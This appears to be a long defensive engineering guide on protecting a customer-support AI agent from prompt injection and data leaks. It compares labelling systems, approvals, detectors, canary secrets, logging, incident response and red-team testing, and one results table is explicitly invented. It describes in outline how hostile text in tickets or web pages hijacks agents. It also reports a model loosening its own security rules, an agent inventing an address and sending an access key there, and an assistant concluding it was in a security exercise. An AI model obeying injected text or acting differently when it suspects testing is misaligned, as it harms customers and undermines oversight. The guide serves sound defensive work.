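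FIDES had unusually good labels in this test because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive. AgentDojo is also dated. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 of its Slack attacks without any policy enforcement.

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). This version has three confidentiality levels: public, private and "user identity", which is for the most sensitive personal data. These are too coarse for the support agent, because customer A's and customer B's records would both get the highest level, so a reply tool that could send one could send the other. The support company needs lists of permitted readers, which Microsoft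 uses in a separate prototype.

### RTBAS, Prompt Flow Integrity and ROPE

Three other systems use labels differently: those in *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025), and *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What it labels | Who writes the policy | What happens when a check fails |
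|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Messages, tool results and tool inputs | The agent's developer | The software blocks the call; Microsoft's release can ask a person instead |
| RTBAS | Sections of the conversation | The developer and the user | The software asks the user |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Tool results, according to their source | Tool developers, and users when they answer alerts | The software asks the user |
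| ROPE | The origin of text that may supply sensitive tool inputs | The developer reviews a table of default rules, and a model adjusts them for each task | The software blocks the call |

RTBAS is designed to avoid restricting a tool call because of irrelevant text the agent read earlier. Before each step, a screener picks out the sections of the conversation that are relevant to that step. The software combines only those sections' labels and hides any section more restricted than the combined label from the model. If the screener overlooks a restricted section, the model can't read it, so the mistake may spoil the task but doesn't cause a leak.

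Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners, a language model and a small classifier, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Both stopped every attack that broke the policy. Without attacks, the agent completed 10% fewer tasks with the language-model screener and 7.4% fewer with the classifier. Completion fell most on Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because many involved acting on content from an untrusted website. The software refused suspicious calls in these tests, so the agent would have completed more tasks if a user had been able to approve them.

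Prompt Flow Integrity splits the agent into two parts. One has full permissions but receives only placeholders for untrusted data, while the other reads the data with restricted permissions. The software alerts the user before untrusted data enters a privileged tool call or the final answer.

No attack succeeded against the system in tests with four models, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever an alert appeared, because the user might refuse. The system raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 if a user had to approve every tool call. At 1.49 alerts per task, the support company would get about 14,900 alerts a day.

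ROPE checks individual values, such as a payment's recipient. By default, a sensitive value might have to appear in the user's request. Depending on the rule, ROPE may also accept a value from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or from protected fields in the user's own records. Before the task starts, a model that never reads tool results adjusts the rules to suit the user's request. ROPE doesn't fix the sequence of tool calls, so the agent can still change its plan.

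Ma and colleagues prove that if a value appears only in text an attacker could write, it can't reach an input that these rules guard. The proof assumes that the platform records origins truthfully, that protected records stay free of outsiders' text, and that the developer's table includes every input that could cause harm. Rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker, because ROPE never interprets the hostile text.

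In tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require an agent to change its plan, 0.2–0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE across four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent using ROPE completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, 15.0% with Prompt Flow Integrity and 6.7% with Progent. Hiding text can introduce errors. In one task, an agent using Prompt Flow Integrity couldn't read a recipient's address, so it made one up and sent an access key there.

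Neither ROPE nor Prompt Flow Integrity tracks who may read each piece of data, so neither would reliably block the reply containing B's record in the worked example. ROPE would confirm that A was a legitimate recipient but would not check the message text. In ROPE's tests, 21 of the 51 successful attacks put harmful text into a message to a permitted recipient, and another 23 worked through the agent's answer to its own user. The support company could use ROPE's method for refunds, but it needs reader lists for replies.

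### The June 2026 adaptive evaluation

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* compares FIDES, RTBAS, CaMeL and other defences that work outside the model. It warns that the evidence for these defences comes mostly from tests against fixed attacks, as it did for classifiers before adaptive attackers defeated them. The paper tested only Progent, which doesn't label data, and compared FIDES, RTBAS and CaMeL without running them.

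The researchers ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and repeated the whole test three times.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests in which the attacker succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed while under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

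Progent's protection held on average against attacks that adapted to it. Results were weaker in the Slack setting, where 10.8% of standard attacks still succeeded and task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two settings provide evidence that Progent works.

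The adaptive attack may also have been weak. It was meant to get the model that writes Progent's rules to approve a harmful action, and the researchers suspect that changing the attack for this purpose made the agent itself less likely to obey it. They call their result consistent with rule-based defences being harder to beat than classifiers, and one small test can't support a stronger claim.

Ma and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a program that repeatedly refined its injections against the running defence. It made almost no difference to the success rate of attacks on ROPE. Attacks on Progent succeeded more than 12% of the time with two of the three models tested, and attacks on Prompt Flow Integrity succeeded more than 10% of the time with one of them. This is better evidence that checking origins can withstand an adaptive attacker, though some of ROPE's developers also built the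 benchmark and the attacking program. Neither evaluation included FIDES or RTBAS.

### Missing and wrong labels

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* predicts that real deployments will fail when they assign origins to data. Even Microsoft has changed its default for unlabelled tools. Its May announcement warned that FIDES would treat their output as trusted and public, but according to its current documentation, the default is untrusted and public.

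The new default is safer against hijacking but no better against leaks. If the support company added an invoice tool and forgot to label it, FIDES would treat every invoice as public, and the agent could send one to anybody. The company should change the default so that only staff may read unlabelled data.

A wrong label can be harder to notice than a missing one. RTBAS let one attack through because the hostile text was in a field that the researchers had labelled trusted. The support company would make the same mistake if it labelled its whole customer database as trusted. It needs to label each field separately, which it can do using its map of who can write where.

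Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted once a classifier had found no injection in it. They warn against relying on this too heavily. An attack that got past the classifier would be labelled trusted, and the later checks would let it influence the agent's actions.

### Over-blocking and growing exceptions

The support agent's tickets are always untrusted. If the model reads a ticket directly and the company counts replies as consequential actions, FIDES's first policy will block every reply. The company can exempt replies from that policy as long as its own code chooses the recipient and checks the list of permitted readers. Refunds and cancellations should stay under the policy and take their inputs from the company's records and the fixed workflow described earlier.

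Reader lists cause a different problem, because they can only get shorter as the agent reads more. If a document search returns a single staff-only page, the agent can no longer send its reply to the customer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case "label explosion", where every item picks up every label and the labels stop being useful. The support company can reduce this problem by keeping staff-only pages out of the agent's search and starting a new session for each ticket.

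Some blocked actions will be legitimate. In one of ROPE's tests, a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill. ROPE reasonably blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have forged.

Cases like this create pressure for exceptions. Prompt Flow Integrity lets a user answer an alert with "Trust Always", and the software then trusts later data with the same recorded source. If that source is a public forum, approving one harmless post could lead the software to trust a stranger's hostile post later.

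Software can also make too many exceptions. When Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to adjust ROPE's rules, it loosened two of them over 60 tasks. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding any loosening cut the rate to zero with every model they tried, but the agent then completed only 15.0–18.3% of ordinary tasks with the three cheaper models.

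The support company should limit each exception to one tool and one kind of data, and give it an owner and an expiry date. For example, an exception that lets staff-only text into replies might cover only one approved paragraph about a product recall.

### Text that loses its origin

A label belongs to a stored item and doesn't automatically follow text copied from it. If an employee copies a paragraph from a ticket into an internal help page, the paragraph takes on the page's trusted label. If that paragraph contains an attacker's instructions, the agent may later read them as the company's own text.

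Software can lose labels in the same way. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that can send private messages and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. The agent could send private data to its own user, read it back through the second tool and then pass it on as public. Every tool that stores data therefore has to store the label too, and every tool that retrieves the data has to return the label with it.

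Cai and Wen's *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) studies cases where a model rewords outside text, makes a decision because of it, or saves it to memory for a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for these kinds of influence as well as direct copying. It substantially outperformed a FIDES-style baseline on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help a company find a gap in its labels but can't block a tool call as it happens.

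The support company is most likely to lose a label in the agent's case notes. When the agent saves a note, the software should attach the combined label of everything the agent has read for that ticket. A note based on A's ticket then stays untrusted, and its contents may go only to A and staff. If the agent reads that note while handling B's ticket, the code will refuse to send the reply to B.

### What to add first

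The support company can start with the check from the worked example, because it already stores an account number with each ticket and customer record:

1. Have each tool return a list of permitted readers with its results. Treat anything without a label as untrusted and readable only by staff.
2. Keep one combined label for each ticket and update it after every tool result. Microsoft and GitHub's experimental version of Copilot CLI, a coding agent, works this way.
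3. Have the mail-sending code check that the recipient is on the list, but only record failures at first.
4. Correct the wrong labels that this trial exposes, then start blocking.
5. Save labels with case notes and anything else the agent writes and may later read.

None of these steps changes the model. The trial in the third step shows how disruptive the check would be. If the code flagged 1% of replies, for example, staff would have 100 a day to examine before the company could safely turn on blocking. Microsoft's release of FIDES has a similar trial mode.

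Tools from other suppliers usually return no labels. Microsoft has published a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and these tools and adds labels to their results. For each tool, a developer has to describe its output, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and choose a policy. A quicker but cruder method uses the descriptions that some tools already provide. The software can treat results from tools that reach outside systems as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private.

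Hiding text in variables requires changing the agent, so it can wait until the reader checks are working. ROPE's origin checks become worthwhile if the company gives the agent a tool that moves money or changes an account. Like Progent and CaMeL, ROPE would require the company itself to supply the trusted request.

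## Adding approvals, independent detectors and logs

Restricted tools and reader lists do not prevent some attacks, such as false advice to customers and fraudulent refund claims. To reduce the remaining risk, the company can have staff approve the most serious actions, run its own detector, and keep logs that help it contain a leak. These measures come after limits on access because they work only if a person or a program recognises that something is wrong.

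### Why frequent approval prompts stop working

People who get many approval requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or turned off prompts for shell commands.

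Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding experiment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The study wasn't independent, since Anthropic used it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than employees would. Even if employees rejected three times as many of these commands, they would still approve more than half.

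Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Some users may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, but it is easier to consider one decision about a whole task carefully than dozens of decisions about its steps.

### Which actions deserve approval

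An action should require human approval if it could do serious harm, is hard to undo and is rare enough for someone to check properly. tianpan.co's *The Guardrail Tax* (2026), an engineer's blog post, gives the example of refunds over $50 and argues for a heavy check on that action rather than every turn of the conversation.

Suppose the support company adds a refund tool, and 2% of tickets lead to a refund, a tenth of which exceed $50. Staff would approve the refunds over $50, about 20 a day, which would take an hour at three minutes each. Code would handle the smaller ones within fixed limits, including a daily total for each customer and for the whole company.

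Staff should also review any reply that the reader check blocked but that seems legitimate. None of these approvals can come from the customer, who may be the attacker.

Some actions shouldn't have an approve button. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The support company could treat bulk exports of customer records the same way.

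### What the approver has to see

A request such as "Send the customer their invoice" doesn't give an approver enough to go on. The screen should show:

- the exact recipient, with a warning if the address isn't the one on file;
- the exact data that will leave, in full and not as a summary;
- the origin of the request, including whose ticket or document led to it and whether that person had signed in.

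Ordinary code should fill in the approval screen from the tool call and the trust labels. If the model wrote the description, a hijacked model could present a payment to a stranger as a routine refund. The approval should cover only that call, so the software has to ask again if the recipient, the amount or the text changes. If nobody answers, the action doesn't go ahead.

The company can test its approvers the way Anthropic did in its experiment, by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse. If they approve most of these, they are probably getting too many requests or too little information.

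### Where to put a detector

A company's own detector can cover text that the provider doesn't scan. Future AGI, which sells detectors, points out that one placed only on users' messages misses hostile text in retrieved documents, while one placed only on the final answer is too late to stop a tool call. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, adds that most existing products weren't built to protect an agent's tool calls. The support company has three useful places for a check:

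1. Scan each ticket before any model reads it.
2. Scan internal documents and case notes when someone, or the agent, saves them.
3. Check each reply before the mail software sends it.

Scanning documents when they are saved, instead of each time the agent retrieves them, avoids many false positives. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tickets a day and reads five documents for each, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts. If the detector scanned all six texts every time and its errors were independent, it would disrupt 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%, of tickets. That is about 300 tickets a day, compared with 50 if it scanned only the ticket each time. Staff would review a wrongly flagged document once, after it is saved.

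The check on replies can be ordinary code that looks for account numbers or email addresses belonging to anyone other than the ticket's customer. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* recommends simple, explainable checks like this, which typically take a few milliseconds. This code will miss private information that has no fixed format, such as the story behind a complaint.

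### Options, delay and false positives

A company can run an open model on its own servers or pay for a service. Morph's *LLM Guardrails (2026)* compares options including the open-source toolkits NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, Meta's model Llama Guard 4, and the commercial services Azure Prompt Shields and Lakera Guard. The Llama Guard models mainly moderate harmful content, and Future AGI rates Llama Guard 3 as weak on prompt injection. Meta has a separate small model for detecting injection, Llama Prompt Guard 2.

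Detectors are now fast. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) timed several on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system with a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. The table also includes Protect, a commercial detector described in *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025).

| Detector | Reported delay per check | Source of the figure |
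|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | About 9 ms | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| Persona Guardrail | 19–25 ms median; 57–61 ms at the 90th percentile | Its developers |
| Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | Over 57 ms | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| Protect | About 67 ms for text, 109 ms for images | Its vendor |

The hardware and workloads differed, so small gaps between rows mean little. None of these delays matters much for emailed tickets. Twenty checks at 67 milliseconds each would add about 1.3 seconds to a reply, so the support company can choose a detector for its accuracy.

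Accuracy is harder to establish. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its detector caught 88% of English prompt injections and a larger rival caught 90%. The same detector caught all but four of 4,417 Russian injections, so a detector's catch rate can depend heavily on the test. The injection tests contained only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) treats false positives on harmless text about sensitive subjects as a critical failure for companies. The support agent would face this problem when a customer forwards a phishing email and asks whether it is genuine.

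Training a detector on the kind of text a company handles may help. In *Fence* (2026), small models trained on artificial examples from financial applications were more accurate and cheaper than detectors based on general language models. But the tests used the developers' internal cases, and artificial attacks may not resemble real ones.

### The claims made for Protect

Avinash, Pareek and Hada work for FutureAGI, which sells Protect. They claim in their paper that Protect outperforms several other detectors and GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. On its product page, the company describes Protect more cautiously, as "competitive overall" with GPT-4.1 and better on prompt injection and data privacy. Protect's claimed speed is plausible for a model of its size, but the evidence for its accuracy has several weaknesses.

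The injection test has 1,000 texts, including 411 attacks. If a detector missed 21 of the attacks, or about 5%, its true miss rate on similar attacks could be roughly 3% to 8%. Avinash and colleagues acknowledge that their injection data are limited.

The labels are a bigger problem because they give Protect an advantage over GPT-4.1. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro review the labels on 48,218 texts across four categories, the combined size of the training and test sets. They changed about 21% of the labels and checked samples by hand, then trained Protect on the results. Its score therefore partly measures how well it agrees with Gemini.

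The injection data also contain no images, so the 109-millisecond figure for images is not evidence that Protect can detect hostile instructions in a screenshot.

### Two detectors can miss the same attacks

When a company adds a second detector to its provider's classifier, the share of attacks that get past both is the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second detector also misses. The table assumes that each detector misses 5% of attacks and that the company gets ten hostile tickets a day.

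| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that both miss | Missed tickets a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | About 9 |
| 60% | 3% | About 110 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 5% | About 180 |

Two detectors are unlikely to make independent errors, because developers often train them on the same public collections of attacks, and any detector has difficulty recognising hostile text that reads like ordinary business correspondence. An adaptive attacker can also keep rewriting a ticket until it passes both.

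A second detector also adds false positives. If each one flags 0.5% of harmless tickets, together they flag between 0.5% and 1%. In the worst case, the two miss the same attacks but flag different harmless tickets, so the company gets twice as many false positives and no extra protection.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier and the testers missed many of the same dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116, and testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of the commands overall. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve a command would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

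A second check is more useful if it examines something the first does not. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding agent with full access. The rate was 5.83% when Auto-review checked the agent's actions. Competing with OpenAI would give Anthropic no reason to exaggerate the benefit of OpenAI's safeguard.

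*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a small model that checks an agent's behaviour against written policies. The model was right 90.1% of the time, while ordinary safety detectors did poorly at the same job. An error rate of about one in ten is too high for the support company to let such a model block replies, but the company could use it to choose which past tickets staff should review.

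Before buying a second detector, the company should run both detectors on the same attacks and the same sample of real tickets, then count the attacks that both miss and the harmless tickets that either one flags.

### An outside detection service reads the data

A detection service has to receive the text it checks. If the support company used one for every ticket, the service's provider would receive 10,000 tickets a day, many with personal details. Under the GDPR, the provider would normally be another processor, and the support company would need a contract with it.

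*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a study showing how data can leak from a supplier without the customers or even the supplier knowing. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained unique fake secrets, so any use of one showed that somebody had read that prompt. The study covered companies that host or resell models, not detection services, but a detection service also receives its customers' text and carries a similar risk.

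Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The host had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers copied them on arrival. The hosts were also processing real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

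In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had Zero Data Retention turned on, a setting meant to stop hosts from keeping prompts after processing them. It can't protect prompts from someone who copies them as they arrive.

Dragos sells security products, but others acted on its findings. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts. It also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 model connections, some as a precaution.

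Security software can itself expose data. The model developer MiniMax said that its monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them and automatically opened some of them (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Some of those requests were marked for Zero Data Retention. MiniMax has since disabled the mechanism where it confirmed the problem. Tickets can contain private links, such as password-reset links, and a scanner that opens one could use it up.

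The support company should ask a detection service what it stores, whether it opens links and which other companies receive the text. It can also remove names and account numbers before sending a ticket, since a detector rarely needs them to recognise an instruction. Running an open detection model on its own servers avoids the extra supplier.

### Planted secrets as an alarm

Dragos recommends that developers plant fake credentials in the text they send to AI services and treat any use of one as an incident. Dragos's own fake secrets included real keys for Amazon's cloud service, tied to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could tell which prompt a used key came from.

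The support company could plant three kinds of secret:

- invented customers in its database, with email addresses that it monitors;
- a fake credential in an internal document;
- a different fake credential in the text it sends to each outside supplier, so that its use identifies the supplier.

No genuine ticket concerns an invented customer, so a lookup of that customer's record should trigger an alarm before any data leaves. If the monitored email address in the record later receives a message, someone has probably obtained the record.

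Invented customer records detect bulk theft much better than small leaks. Suppose 200 of 200,000 customer records are invented and an attacker takes *k* records at random. The chance of taking at least one invented record is about 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is 0.1% for one record, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

A thief may also never use what they stole. Attackers tried some of Dragos's keys within hours because cloud accounts are immediately valuable, but a list of customers' addresses might go unused for months. Planted links, on the other hand, cause false alarms because mail filters and security scanners open links automatically.

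### What to log

When an alarm goes off, the company has to reconstruct what the agent read and did. It should keep one record per ticket that contains:

- the source and trust label of everything the model read, and which model and host processed it;
- every tool call, with its exact inputs, the numbers of the records it returned and the policy check's decision;
- every detector's score, version and threshold;
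- every approval, with the approver's name and what the screen showed;
- the text and recipient of every reply, and every outside address the software contacted;
- everything the agent saved to memory or loaded from it.

TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, also recommends logging detector decisions with the model call, so a reviewer can see which detector flagged which message. The agent must not be able to edit or delete its own logs.

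Attackers can also target the logs. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that a coding agent at the model host Together AI accidentally published an access token, which someone used to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. The support company should log record numbers instead of whole customer records, and let only a few people read the full text of tickets.

The Together AI leak also shows why it helps to log the host and time of each request. The leak mainly affected requests to three models on four days between June 24 and July 14. If the support company had used those models and kept such logs, it would have started by reviewing about 40,000 tickets instead of all 210,000 from those three weeks. By November, when OpenRouter was listing the incident, any logs deleted after 90 days would have been gone.

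### Signals that should stop the agent

With 10,000 tickets a day, nobody can watch the logs continuously, so software has to stop the agent when certain signals appear. An attacker might trigger these signals deliberately to shut down the support desk, so any signal that one customer can easily trigger should stop only that customer's ticket.

| Signal | Likely explanation | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
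| Someone uses a planted secret, or the agent looks up an invented customer | Stolen data or a failed access limit | The whole agent |
| The software tries to contact an address that isn't on the approved list | Hijacked software or a badly configured tool | The whole agent |
| A reply contains another customer's account number | A wrong label or a bug in the lookup tool | The reply, and the whole agent if it happens on a second ticket |
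| The policy check refuses three tool calls on one ticket | An injection or a broken workflow | The ticket |
| The policy check refuses the same unusual call for several customers | Hostile text in a shared document or in memory | The whole agent |
| Someone uses the agent's credential from an unfamiliar network or at an odd hour, or creates new access keys with it | A stolen credential | The credential |

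The newsletter tl;dr sec lists activity from unusual networks or at unusual hours, and new access keys, among the signs that someone has stolen the key to an AI service. While the agent is stopped, tickets can wait for staff or go to a version of the agent that answers only from public help pages.

### The first steps after a suspected leak

1. Stop the agent and copy its logs and stored memory, so that later steps don't destroy the evidence.
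2. Revoke every credential the agent used, including its keys for the model provider, the database and the mail service. The company should also replace any password or key that appeared in an affected prompt. Cornelißen advises treating everything in those prompts as disclosed and checking the related accounts for unusual activity.
3. Clear the stored memory, including case notes, or restore a copy from before the attack. Otherwise a saved instruction could take effect again as soon as the agent restarts.
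4. Trace the source by working back from the harmful tool call to the text that the model had read. Then search other tickets, documents and notes for similar text.
5. Identify the affected customers from the record numbers in the logs, and compare what the agent looked up with what actually left.

Red Canary, a security company, recommends having procedures for replacing exposed credentials quickly. The support agent's credentials for individual tickets expire within minutes, so the urgent ones to replace are the longer-lived keys its software uses.

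Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the affected customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high. It can send the regulator more details later, so it shouldn't wait for a complete list of customers before reporting.

The company should keep the agent offline until it has closed the path the attack used. Deleting the hostile ticket isn't enough, because the attacker can file another.

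## Testing the deployment and deciding whether to release it

The company still needs to check whether the support agent's new controls work as intended. It should test its own code first, because that takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model.

### Replacing the model with a script

The company's controls should work no matter what the model outputs. To test this, developers assume that an attacker has already hijacked the model, and they replace it with a script that requests the actions an attacker would want. They don't need to know any injection techniques.

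The test runs on a copy of the system with the same code, rules and network settings, but with invented customer records. Each record contains a unique marker so testers can recognise it if it turns up elsewhere. A stand-in mail server saves messages instead of delivering them. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, used similar stand-ins for email, text messages and social media in a lab test of the agent OpenClaw. In that test, a malicious web page got the agent to read local documents and send unauthorised messages.

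For the support agent, the script should:

- request other customers' records, including while many tickets are open at once;
- call the removed tools by their old names, and the remaining tools with extra fields, such as a second recipient;
- fill in the workflow's form with values that aren't on the allowed list;
- write replies containing links, images and other customers' account numbers;
- save one customer's details in a case note, then ask for that note during another customer's ticket;
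- try to connect from the agent's server to addresses that aren't approved, and to approved services with someone else's credential.

Opening many tickets at once can reveal whether the software mixes up their credentials, a fault that might never appear if the script handled one ticket at a time.

Testers should check what the database returned, what the mail server received and what the proxy let through. If another customer's record reached the prompt, the deployment has failed the test, even if nothing left the company.

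A broken test can also appear to pass. If the lookup tool is down, for example, no records will leak. The script should therefore include some permitted requests, which must succeed. Testers should also briefly turn off each control and confirm that the test then reports a leak.

The company can run this test automatically whenever its code changes. But the test can't measure how often an attack would fool the real model, and harmful actions that the rules permit, such as sending false advice, will still go through.

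### Attacking the real model

Next, the company reconnects the model and attacks it through tickets and documents. It needs attacks written for its own agent. *Beyond Instruction Override*, a 2026 benchmark, notes that each of its cases fits the tools, records and decisions of one simulated environment and would need redesigning for a real deployment.

General attacks are useful too. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the cloud company Lambda, groups 1,433 successful attacks from a competition. A meaningful share used the same kind of persuasion whatever the agent's job, and one kind worked against both an expense-approval agent and a supply agent. The support company should therefore combine attacks from public collections with test cases for each path on its map.

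The attacks also have to be realistic. OpenAI wanted GPT-Red's attacks to change only what a real attacker could change. A tester attacking the support agent may write anything in a ticket but may not alter the account number that the website attaches to it. Some testers should also adapt their attacks in response to the agent's replies. The company could give them an ordinary customer's access and 250 attempts on each path, and let them read every reply.

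*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment that shows what can go wrong with such a test. Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant and try to make it leak a file of secrets. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions not to reply to emails, although it was able to.

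At first, the assistant processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, it saved a note to memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. Google also suspended the assistant's email account for three days. The support company can avoid these problems by starting each attempt in a new session with empty memory, mixing attacks with ordinary tickets, and using the stand-in mail server.

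Willison (2026) took the result as further evidence that providers' training has made injection much harder. He still wouldn't recommend a production system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail.

### Changing one variable at a time

If the company changes the model and rewrites the standing instructions in the same week, it can't tell which of them changed the attack success rate. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks. Salbego is the founder and CEO of ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the results. But isolating variables is standard experimental practice and doesn't depend on his results.

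The same principle can separate the model from the controls around it. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) tested six models behind one boundary and reported that nothing left the company.

Even a careful comparison can mislead. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes four small studies, each varying one factor. In the study that varied the position of the hostile text, 67% of successful attacks came through the first tool result. In the comparison of models, however, Claude Haiku was cautious about calling tools at all, and the researchers couldn't fully separate this caution from resistance to hostile instructions. The support company should therefore record whether the model read the hostile text and whether it completed the customer's task.

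The company measures what each layer of protection contributes by removing that layer and repeating the same tests. Suppose it tries each of 60 attack cases ten times and also runs 1,000 past tickets with the personal details replaced. In the invented results below, "access limits" means the credential for each ticket, the fixed recipient and the reader check.

| Layer removed | Model followed hostile text (of 600 attempts) | Protected data left (of 600) | Ordinary tickets resolved (of 1,000) | Harmless tickets flagged (of 1,000) | Median time |
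|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 830 | 9 | 6.1 s |
| Provider's classifier | 13 | 0 | 832 | 5 | 5.8 s |
| Company's detector | 6 | 0 | 833 | 5 | 6.0 s |
| Fixed workflow | 19 | 0 | 940 | 9 | 9.4 s |
| Access limits | 4 | 0 | 831 | 9 | 6.1 s |
| Fixed workflow and access limits | 19 | 17 | 945 | 9 | 9.3 s |

Removing only the access limits makes no difference to leaks, because the workflow takes the account number from the customer's sign-in and the model never chooses a record. When the workflow was removed as well, data leaked in 17 attempts. The company should therefore test removing layers in pairs wherever two of them protect the same path, since removing just one may not show whether it matters.

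The case for the company's own detector is weaker. It flags four more harmless tickets per 1,000, or about 40 a day, and the difference between four and six successful attacks could easily be due to chance. The fixed workflow has a much larger drawback. Without it, the agent would resolve another 1,100 tickets a day, saving staff about 92 hours at five minutes per ticket. The company might eventually keep the workflow only for tickets that can lead to a refund or an account change.

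Some providers won't turn off their classifier for a customer's test, in which case the company can measure only the combined effect of the classifier and the model's training. The company also shouldn't assume that results for one model apply to another. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that stronger standing instructions were the most effective single defence tested, but their effect on useful work varied between models.

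The 9,600 test runs in the table would cost about $800 at roughly eight cents each, the cost per email in Irarrázaval's experiment, so even a small company could afford to repeat the tests. Reviewers should also read a sample of the replies. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) warns that attack success and usefulness scores can both miss some of a defence's drawbacks.

### Thousands of attacks, but few techniques

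A large number of test attacks is reassuring only if the attacks differ from one another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained the models on the successful attacks and tested them against three unfamiliar ones.

Reinforcement learning rewarded a model for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker, while supervised training had it copy correct actions. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

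| Model and training method | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer | Attacks collected: PISmith | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
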